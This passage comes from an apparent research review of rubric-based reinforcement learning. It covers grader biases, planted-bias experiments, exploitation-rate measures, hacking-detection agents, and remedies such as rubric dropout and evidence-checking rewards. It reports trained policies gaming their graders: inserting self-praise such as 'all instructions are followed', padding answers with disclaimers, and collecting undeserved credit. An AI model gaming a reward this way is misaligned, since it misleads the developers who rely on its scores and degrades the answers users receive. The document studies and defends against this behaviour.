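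Some of these failures may come from the small model that wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, although the researchers checked its output. Larger graders probably do better. Still, all these verdicts were yes/no, and they seem to have depended more on the criterion's topic than on what it required. Bagaria and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could predict the verdicts better than chance from the criterion alone. A grader that returned "met" for "tells the patient to stop once their readings are normal", whatever the letter advised, would penalize safe and dangerous letters equally.

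*JudgeSense* (2026) tested the second requirement by rewording the grader's instructions. Rewording changed verdicts more than repeating the same instructions did, and the effect was larger for ratings than for choices between responses. This is some evidence for yes/no criteria, although choosing between responses differs from judging a single requirement. The benchmark had to be corrected because it originally listed the right response first in every pair, so a grader that always answered "A" would have looked perfect.

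### Expert prose and machine prose

Several of these biases can combine to favor the fluent but poor text that people call "AI slop". Meta described its work on the problem in a September 2026 blog post. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the Meta researcher Jason Weston, when announcing the post, claimed the team had solved the problem.

Li and colleagues took good published papers and removed one section from each, such as the introduction. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 wrote replacements of similar length, and the same models compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. They preferred the machine-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges scored the sections against rubrics that GPT-5.6 designed for the task, the machine-written section scored higher every time.

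The rubrics made things worse because they listed the claims, methods and results that a section should mention, which favored introductions that retold the whole paper. The human authors lost points for leaving much of this out on purpose. *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compares literature reviews, found a similar reversal. Experts ranked the human drafts first, but a Qwen model gave those drafts a chess-style rating of 310 for overall usefulness and gave GPT-5.2's drafts 2490. The model agreed moderately well with the experts only on whether a review covered the expected papers.

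Meta's remedy, Reinforcement Learning from eXpert-Aligned Rubrics (RL-XAR), assumes that expert text is better than machine-written text and changes the rubrics until expert text scores higher. One model writes rubrics from a set of instructions, and a grader uses them to score expert and machine-written sections. Another model examines the cases where the machine-written section scored higher and revises the instructions, within a length limit, to increase the experts' lead. On five held-out papers, that lead rose from an average of −4.2 points to a peak of 2.76, mostly because the machine-written sections scored lower. The final rubrics reward selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

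Li and colleagues then used the rubrics to train Qwen3.5-27B. For the paper sections, they updated the rubrics to catch the trained model's remaining faults and trained it again. In the table, GPT-5.6 is the grader and expert writing scores 10.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Continuing a story | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
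| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

The trained model has an advantage in this comparison because it trained on the rubrics used for stories and Wikipedia, and on two of the three sets used for papers. Li and colleagues attribute the poor Wikipedia result partly to the grader used in training. They found that rubrics need a capable grader, since a weaker one still preferred machine-written stories and Wikipedia sections even when it used the improved rubrics.

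The human evidence consists of 38 blind comparisons, all judged by the researchers themselves. They preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. They are experts on their own papers, and the margins are wide. But the comparisons only show that the researchers who trained the model think training improved it. They don't compare its writing with the expert originals, or with the writing of a model trained on ordinary rubrics, which would be the real test of the remedy.

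A further check supports the view that the rubrics measure quality. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper was well written, 0.95 when it was average and 0.37 when it was poorly written. Since even the poorly written human sections scored higher, the rubrics might also detect human authorship.

The trained model also began writing longer sentences, which the grader missed. In its stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. Li and colleagues added a program that measured features such as sentence length and multiplied the rubric reward by how closely they matched the human text. The average sentence length fell to 20 words, and the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

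### Planting a bias and watching training

With an ordinary grader, it is hard to tell which bias a policy is exploiting or when it began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant one known bias at a time. Their training environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

$$R = s_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

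where *s*_clean is an ordinary rubric score and *b* is 1 if a second grader detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The feature is a set of specific words, a fixed layout, a phrase of blessing (called tone) or praise of the response by itself. Because the two parts are separate, the researchers can watch the reward rise while the clean score stalls or falls.

For each bias, they trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions from HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of prompts with detailed instructions. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. The exceptions were the tone bias on VerInstruct and the layout bias on HealthBench, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features by chance on those prompts.

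Wang and colleagues distinguish how easily a policy discovers a bias from how far it can exploit that bias. They measure discovery by the training step at which hacking begins, and exploitation by how fast the feature spreads afterwards. To explain differences in discovery, they calculate an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. For example, if a fifth of the good responses contain self-praise (odds of 1 to 4) and a third of the bad ones do (odds of 1 to 2), the ratio is 0.5. The last column of the table shows how often the policy could produce the feature when a prompt asked for it.

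| Dataset | Planted bias | Odds ratio | Hacking begins (step) | Produced on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 99% |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 100% |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 66% |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 95% |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 95% |

Tone and specific words were the easiest features to discover. Within each dataset, hacking began earlier when the feature was associated with good responses, presumably because training reinforced both. The pattern is less consistent across datasets, where the run with the highest odds ratio was the third to start hacking, and six runs are few to generalize from.

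Once the policy had found a bias, the frequency of every feature except layout rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps. Layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and a larger bonus didn't speed it up. The policy apparently had difficulty producing the layout at all.

Self-praise was easy to exploit but slow to appear, so a developer who inspected the responses only up to step 400 would have seen little wrong. It also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias.

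Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset of hacking from training logs. It receives the prompts, responses, rubrics and total rewards, but not the clean scores or the planted bias. It compares early and late responses, guesses which feature is becoming more common, counts that feature with a program and narrows down the step at which the increase began. The reference onset is a range of steps because it depends on the thresholds chosen. The best version of the agent placed the onset inside this range in four of the six runs and missed it by five and six steps in the other two. General coding agents also detected the hacking in all six runs, but their errors across the runs totaled between 80 and 329 steps. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed the hacking in three runs.

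All six runs contained hacking, so these figures don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large bonus, which is easier to find than several weak ones acting together.

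## How trained models exploit the grader and the rubric

In ordinary training nobody plants the bias, so when the reward rises while the responses get worse, a developer has to work out why. The grader may have given credit that the rubric doesn't allow, or it may have correctly applied a rubric that left out something important.

A model writing the patient's letter can exploit either the grader or the rubric. The dosage criterion requires a time of day, so a grader that accepts "one 5 mg tablet a day" gives credit by mistake, which a more careful grader would fix. But a letter might also meet every criterion and add "If you miss a tablet, take two the next day". Even a perfect grader would give this dangerous letter full marks, because no criterion covers missed tablets.

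### Two graders and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues ran an experiment to measure the two failures separately. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. All other settings were the same. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the results but never supplied a reward.

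To choose the two graders, the researchers had several candidates judge the untrained policy's responses to 1,000 prompts per subject and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority verdict. The table gives percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Wrongly credits: medicine | Wrongly credits: science | Wrongly rejects: medicine | Wrongly rejects: science | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science |
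|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 7.7 | 8.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 91.0 | 90.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7.7 | 13.0 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 89.4 | 84.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3 | 19.8 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 82.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 31.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 61.9 | 67.5 |

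The weakest graders err mostly by giving too much credit. GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all the medical criteria, which is roughly 15% of the unmet ones, since the untrained policy met only about 30%. GPT-OSS-120B is far more accurate but costs substantially more to run.

### Credit that the panel rejects

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at 300 test prompts and picked out the criteria that the grader now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

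$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If a letter newly earns five points for dizziness and three for dosage, and the whole panel rejects the dosage credit, the rate is 3/8, or 38%. The measure is conservative because a credit counts as rejected only if every panel member rejects it.

With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-grader medical run with larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

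Part of that climb may come from how the rate is calculated. If 100 new credits include 61 deserved and 39 undeserved ones, the rate is 39%. If the policy later makes fewer real improvements and earns only 21 deserved credits alongside the same 39 undeserved ones, the rate rises to 65%, even though the grader makes no more mistakes. The rewards are better evidence that undeserved credit built up. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept rising to the end, while the panel's reward for the medical responses rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by the middle of training and then slipped to 0.36.

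HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. With the weak grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. On these figures, the drop was about a fifth of the gain, though the paper reports a quarter. With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The 15% to 21% under the strong grader is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro F1 of 80.2% in medicine and 80.1% in science, and the panel members ranged from 79.4% to 81.3%. It was therefore about as accurate as the models that checked it, and some of the credits they rejected may have been deserved. GPT-4o mini was clearly worse, at 76.3% and 74.5%. The graded responses came from older GPT-4 models, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate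 any of the graders are on responses from a policy that has learned to exploit one.

### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the grader and the panel and described in one sentence why the mistake had happened. A smaller model then sorted these descriptions into categories. The examples in the table apply the categories to the patient's letter.

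| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement counts as all of it | 36.0% | "One 5 mg tablet a day" passes for the dose and the time of day |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | "It relaxes your blood vessels" passes for saying that the tablet lowers blood pressure |
| Related content counts as the required content | 29.4% | "Some patients feel dizzy" passes for saying what to do about dizziness |

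Nearly all of the first group, 32.9% of the total, were criteria that required two parts when the response supplied only one. Rubric writers can remove most of these chances to exploit the rubric by giving each part its own criterion. That doesn't help with the other two groups, where the criterion may already have only one part.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were almost the same for both graders and changed little during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the mistakes reflect limits of rubric grading in general rather than of one model. The similarity could also come partly from the sorting, because a single model described all the cases and was instructed to leave out their subject matter.

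### A signal for when to stop

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten responses to each test prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The software then calculates how probable the same policy finds those responses with the rubric and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big[\,\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\,\big]$$

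Here *ℓ* is the average log-probability per token. The result, called the self-internalization gap, is normally negative because the responses suit a policy that is given the rubric. If each token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes more as it would with the rubric, even when it isn't given one.

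In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Under the weak grader, the gap was closest to zero midway through training, while the training reward peaked at or near the end. Stopping at the smallest gap had only a small practical benefit, though. Across the three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13 points of panel reward (out of 100), while stopping at the highest training reward lost between 0.45 and 1.81.

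The method works because the policy does well when it can read the rubric. Even before training, it earned a panel reward of 0.75 on the medical prompts with the rubric and 0.25 without it, and the reward without the rubric never rose above 0.38 during training. But this also means the gap can detect only grader failure, because a policy that has learned to write exactly what an incomplete rubric rewards would have a gap near zero.

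### When the rubric is at fault

To look for rubric failure, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the original model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of responses once with the rubric and once without it. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Both comparisons had a majority winner on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the panel chose the original without the rubric and the trained policy with it. The opposite switch occurred on only eight.

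When judging without the rubric, the panel also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, and the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A stronger grader reduced the drop in the overall rating but did not prevent it. According to GPT-5.4 alone, the rating fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong grader, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one.

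Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in how the rubrics distribute weight. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a list, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the response to be correct or to avoid a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

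*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes an extreme example from the same collection, a medical rubric for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One sentence saying that it usually happens between ages one and four would answer the question. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a separate section on the upper age limit, a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the injury, each used at least twice. Two criteria call for a focused, brief answer, but a policy that followed them would lose points on many of the others.

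The evidence that these weights caused the decline is only correlational. For a given prompt, responses from checkpoints that met more presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), so the longer responses seem to contain more mistakes because they make more claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the policy with different weights to see whether the problem went away. They acknowledge that they ran each setting only once, and that a panel of models may make the same mistakes as the graders it checks.

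### Are the judges without a rubric biased?

The case for rubric failure depends on trusting judges that had no rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues told these judges to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter response that is fully accurate. The correctness scale also counts errors. One or two minor errors earn a 5 and five or more earn a 1, so a response three times as long with the same error rate gets a lower score. That may be the right standard for medical advice, but it lowers the scores of the kind of response that training had produced.

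The effect was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the responses grew less. The overall rating without a rubric fell by 0.24 there instead of 1.02. The judges preferred the original on 57% of the prompts with a majority winner in both comparisons. Meanwhile, the policy's score on the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.212 to 0.308. Those rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and on faults to avoid, which may partly explain the smaller conflict.

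*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a fairer test, which uses criteria that training never rewarded. The policy was again trained on medical rubrics from RubricHub. A model then graded it on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics and on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. After training, the score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the ordinary rubrics but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the separate criteria. The same model graded both sets, so a general bias against the policy's style can't easily explain why only one score fell. Length doesn't explain the drop either, since a policy trained with half the response limit wrote 42% less and still scored only 27.1 on the separate criteria.

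The paper also had two models compare responses without any rubric. The table shows how often each preferred the untrained model.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, judges without a rubric almost never prefer the untrained model. In science, the two judges disagree almost completely, so a single judge's preference there is very weak evidence. The decline in medicine is probably real, although its size depends on the instructions given to the judges, and whether there is a decline in science is still unclear. In both studies, models rather than doctors compared the responses.

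### Missing criteria or added-up points?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a different explanation for the decline. In a weighted sum, a response can make up for missing the most important point by covering several easy ones. To measure this incentive, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

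They then trained new policies on the same criteria, word for word, but combined the verdicts differently. When the grader gave credit for a group of related criteria only if all of them were met, the score on the physicians' separate criteria was 34.9 instead of 26.0. When the grader gave a single score for the whole list, it was 36.7. The full method, which rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit, reached 36.8.

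Changing the points system recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so that system accounts for part of it. All these policies still scored far below the untrained model's 54.1. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could account for much of the remaining loss, because no way of combining criteria can penalize a fault that none of them covers.

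### Dropping criteria at random

If a policy keeps collecting points from the same easy criteria, a developer can make those points less dependable. Yang and colleagues remove a random share of the criteria at every training step and calculate the reward from the rest:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here *s*_k is the verdict on criterion *k*, *w*_k is its weight, and *m*_k is 1 if the criterion is kept and 0 if it is dropped. All rollouts for a prompt share the same selection so that GRPO compares letters graded on the same criteria. At least three criteria are always kept. The grader already judges the full rubric in one call, so the method requires no extra grader calls.

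For example, one letter might lead its group by five points on a single criterion, while another leads its group by one point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has an even chance of being dropped, both leads average 2.5 points, but the first lead disappears half the time and the second only once in 32. The policy therefore gets a steadier signal from responses that are better in many respects. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as an intuition, not a proven mechanism.

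The trained models had 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini was the grader during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the medical policies on HealthBench-Hard and the science policies on unseen questions from the ResearchQA benchmark. Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy trained without dropout peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies.

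| Subject | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average, steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The gains of 2.0 and 7.0 points in the last column come mostly from scores declining more slowly. A developer who could stop each run at its best checkpoint would gain only 0.3 points from dropout in medicine and 2.3 in science. Even with dropout, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. For the smaller policies, the late gains ranged from 0 to 5.3 points. In the medical runs, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a lower score than dropping none, presumably because too little of the rubric was left.

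Randomly dropping rubric criteria is less effective when some criteria are duplicates. If a rubric states the same requirement three times and each copy has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points at the same dropout rate.

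Most grading mistakes remain with dropout: at step 600, GPT-4o mini still wrongly credited 37.9% of the medical criteria by Claude's standard, compared with 41.5% without dropout. The method shouldn't help much against a feature that makes the grader lenient on every criterion, since it raises the reward whichever criteria are selected. The method also can't penalize the advice to take two tablets, because no criterion covers it. With one exception, each result comes from a single run.

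### Deleting the evidence

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a grader's credit depends on the content a criterion requires. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 make two copies of each, one with only the required content removed and one with only the general remarks removed. The table shows how often the grader still gave credit.

| Grader | Required content removed | General remarks removed |
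|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The first column should be close to zero. Some credit may have remained because GPT-5.5 missed a relevant phrase, but it would need to have missed a great many to explain 82%. In one case, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent operation and whether the schedule differs between regions. The criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only says that guidelines vary by region, and the grader marks the criterion as met.

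To prevent this, Fan and Yoon have the grader give three scores between 0 and 1 for each criterion, and count only the lowest:

$$\rho = \min(u_{\text{satisfied}},\; u_{\text{present}},\; u_{\text{supported}})$$

The scores measure whether the response fulfills the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether evidence supports it. A letter that gives the dose but no time of day might get 0.9, 0.5 and 1.0 on the dosage criterion, and would earn 0.5, the lowest of the three. Two further scores apply to the whole response. One caps the reward if the response's claims lack support, and the other lowers it for padding, incoherence or irrelevance. Both can penalize faults that no criterion covers, as can an overall mark that a developer adds to a rubric.

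The method also uses a small separate model to answer multiple-choice questions from the policy's response alone, and correct answers add to the reward. After each stage of training, the software gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and rewrites unclear criteria if the new wording improves agreement with a reference panel.

The clearest results come from PubMedQA, where each question has a fixed answer of yes, no or maybe.

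| Policy | Ordinary GRPO | Best other training algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

Fan and Yoon's method beats the best of the other training algorithms by 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per setting. They emphasize the larger gains over ordinary GRPO, which range from 6.0 to 20.4 points, but other algorithms achieved most of that improvement without the new reward. For the smaller Qwen model, removing the evidence checks lowered the accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard from 13.0 to 11.8, so the checks seem to help somewhat.

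Benchmark scores don't measure whether a response still gets credit after the relevant content is removed. The same grader gives all three scores for a criterion, and a grader that hallucinates a time of day when judging whether the letter meets the dosage criterion could do so again when judging whether the letter contains a time of day.

### Criteria against known tricks

Some policies learn to address the grader directly. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open-weight model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions. Early in the experiments, the model began adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. It did so without the planted reward for self-praise that Wang and colleagues had to use.

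He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of odd artifacts such as lengthy self-evaluation, and the other requires it to be complete, with no sentence cut off at the end. The reward is 1 if the response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, so failing either new criterion reduces it to 0. In a weighted sum, a response with lengthy self-evaluation would lose only a few points, and the policy might regain them by fooling the grader on other criteria.

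The two criteria reportedly solved the problem fully, but the evidence given is examples, not counts. In one example, a teacher asks for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. With the two criteria, the policy writes five jokes. Without them, it follows most jokes with an explanation of which requirements the joke meets, announces a revision, and repeats the whole set several times.

A better grader also helped. He et al. trained a grader on human verdicts, which raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini at 0.723. A policy trained with the original grader ended a children's party invitation with a count of its exclamation marks and a series of rewrites, while the policy trained with the improved grader wrote only the invitation.

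The strict reward, which requires a response to meet every criterion, may also have contributed. Replacing it with a reward for the share of criteria met lowered the score on the team's own benchmark from 58.1 to 53.6. However, that benchmark also counts a response only if it meets every criterion, which favors the strict reward.

This remedy covers only tricks that someone has already noticed. The policy that writes the patient's letter might stop praising itself and claim that "our pharmacist has checked every detail", which is neither self-evaluation nor an unfinished sentence. Yang and colleagues' RubricArmor searches for flawed responses that score well and repairs the rubric before training, which could reveal some of these gaps earlier.

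### Telling the best responses apart

Training concentrates on whichever responses score highest, so mistakes at the top of the scale should matter most. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, make this argument precise for training that penalizes drift from the original model. The ideal result of such training multiplies the original probability of each response by

$$e^{r/\beta}$$

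and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Here *r* is the reward and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and *β* is 0.2, the top-scoring tenth of responses ends up with 40% of the total probability and the lowest-scoring tenth with 0.4%.

By the same formula, a grader does much more harm by ranking bad responses at the top than by misordering the good ones. If true quality is also spread evenly from 0 to 1, the untrained model averages 0.50, and training on a correct ranking raises that to 0.81. If the grader reverses the order within the best tenth, the average is still 0.80. If it swaps the worst tenth with the best, the average drops to 0.45, which is lower than before training. A weaker penalty makes reversing the best tenth more harmful, but the loss never exceeds 0.10.

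Zhang and colleagues nevertheless focus on ranking good responses. They collect strong responses to each prompt from other models, score them with the current rubric and take the top two. GPT-4.1 then looks for differences between them and turns those differences into new or sharper criteria. The whole cycle can repeat. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on medical prompts. The last column shows how often, in a separate test, the rubric gives the better of two strong responses the higher score, with ties counted as mistakes.

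| Responses used to refine the rubric | Wins against a stronger model (%) | HealthBench score | Better response scores higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 0.300 | 40.3 |
| One pair from a weaker model | 22.4 | 0.291 | 42.2 |
| One pair from a strong model | 26.5 | 0.316 | 45.8 |
| Four pairs from a strong model | 31.4 | 0.335 | 49.2 |
| Four pairs from several strong models | 34.4 | 0.351 | 47.9 |

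GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged which responses won. This was deliberate, to keep differences between two models' preferences from affecting the comparison, but the wins therefore measure only how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are more independent, and they rose too. In longer runs, policies trained on the refined rubrics took longer to decline in quality.

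Even the best of these rubrics correctly ordered fewer than half of the pairs of strong responses. Refinement also tends to add more things for a response to mention. In the example that Zhang and colleagues print, two strong answers about a seriously ill patient had tied until a new criterion gave credit for saying that the patient needs an urgent scan. Only 6.6% of the changes to the medical rubrics introduced penalties or prohibitions, and more of these came from comparing weaker responses than from comparing strong ones. Refining a rubric this way could therefore add to the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found, where nine-tenths of the weight already rewards what a response includes.

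## Whether rubric training carries over to new tasks and other judges

If a policy has mainly learned to include more things in its responses, its gains should shrink when a different judge grades it or when the task changes. Papers on rubric training often report that it "generalizes", but the tests behind this claim vary widely in strength. The table lists them roughly from weak to strong, and the last column gives an explanation that a good result would not rule out.

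| Test | For the patient's letter | What could still explain a gain |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts, same grader and kind of rubric | Letters about other tablets, graded as in training | The policy exploits the grader |
| Different grader | The same rubrics, applied by another company's model | The rubrics leave something out |
| Rubrics by other people | Criteria from doctors at another surgery | Both sets of rubrics reward coverage |
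| No rubric | A model picks the better of two letters | The model prefers length or polish |
| Human experts | Doctors pick the better letter | The gain is limited to one subject |
| Other subjects | Letters about a school trip | Most rubrics reward the same general habits |
| Checkable answers | Exam questions about doses | Any reinforcement learning would have helped |

The order is only rough because some of the tests change the judge and others change the task. A study can test a policy on a new subject and still grade it with the same models and the same style of rubric.

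### New prompts and a familiar grader

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest gains, but on the weakest kind of test. GPT-OSS-120B turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection into questions, each with a source passage and a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the grader, GPT-OSS-20B, also received the passage. On held-out questions, the policy earned 26.1% of the available points before training and 71.7% afterwards. A copy trained to imitate answers based on the same collection earned 41.8%.

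The same model graded answers in both training and testing, and a larger model from its family wrote the rubrics. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that the result can't rule out exploitation of that grader. The policy also never saw the passages behind the held-out questions, so it probably didn't learn many of the facts in them. Its scores must have risen largely for other reasons, such as using more precise terms, adding caveats and covering more points. Some of that may be real improvement, but each criterion comes with a list of expected keywords, and a policy can match more of them just by using more technical vocabulary.

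Gains on new prompts don't always come from longer answers. In the small training run by Rao and Callison-Burch, the average validation response shrank by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens, while the average score rose slightly.

### Other graders and other people's rubrics

Evaluating a policy with a model closely related to its training grader is a weak test of whether gains carry over to other judges. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues trained policies on everyday chat with GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, then evaluated them with GPT-4.1. With directly written rubrics, a 3-billion-parameter policy's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 17.3% to 24.0%, but its length-corrected win rate rose only from 16.7% to 18.8%. Its score on BiGGen-Bench, also judged by GPT-4.1, barely changed, from 64.2 to 64.4.

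A grader from the same model family as the training grader can also understate how much a policy has worsened. The medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained with a model from the Doubao family as its grader. A Doubao model and DeepSeek-V4-Pro later judged the policy's answers on the physicians' separate criteria. The share of criteria that the Doubao model passed and DeepSeek failed rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward. Both graders' scores fell, but the Doubao model's fell less.

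*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest positive result on rubrics written by other people. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written training data and so has an interest in the outcome. Their experts wrote 1,000 prompts with many interlocking requirements, such as scheduling problems and business documents. The median prompt had 19 criteria. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained on these prompts met 15.5 percentage points more of the criteria on held-out prompts. It also gained 8.4 points on AdvancedIF and 10.1 on MultiChallenge, two benchmarks whose rubrics other teams wrote. MultiChallenge uses multi-turn conversations, although all the training prompts were single-turn.

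More than half of the gain therefore seems to remain when the rubrics have different authors, although the benchmarks differ in difficulty and the figures aren't strictly comparable. The three tests still have a lot in common, since they all measure how well a model follows detailed instructions and grade with human-written criteria much like those in training.

### Rubicon, tested twice

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model called Rubicon-preview and released it, so other researchers could test it. They report an average gain of 5.2 points across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following, from only about 5,000 training examples. The training set is small partly because they filtered it heavily, starting with more than 900,000 examples and keeping prompts on which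 the model's answers received middling scores. They also built more than 10,000 rubrics.

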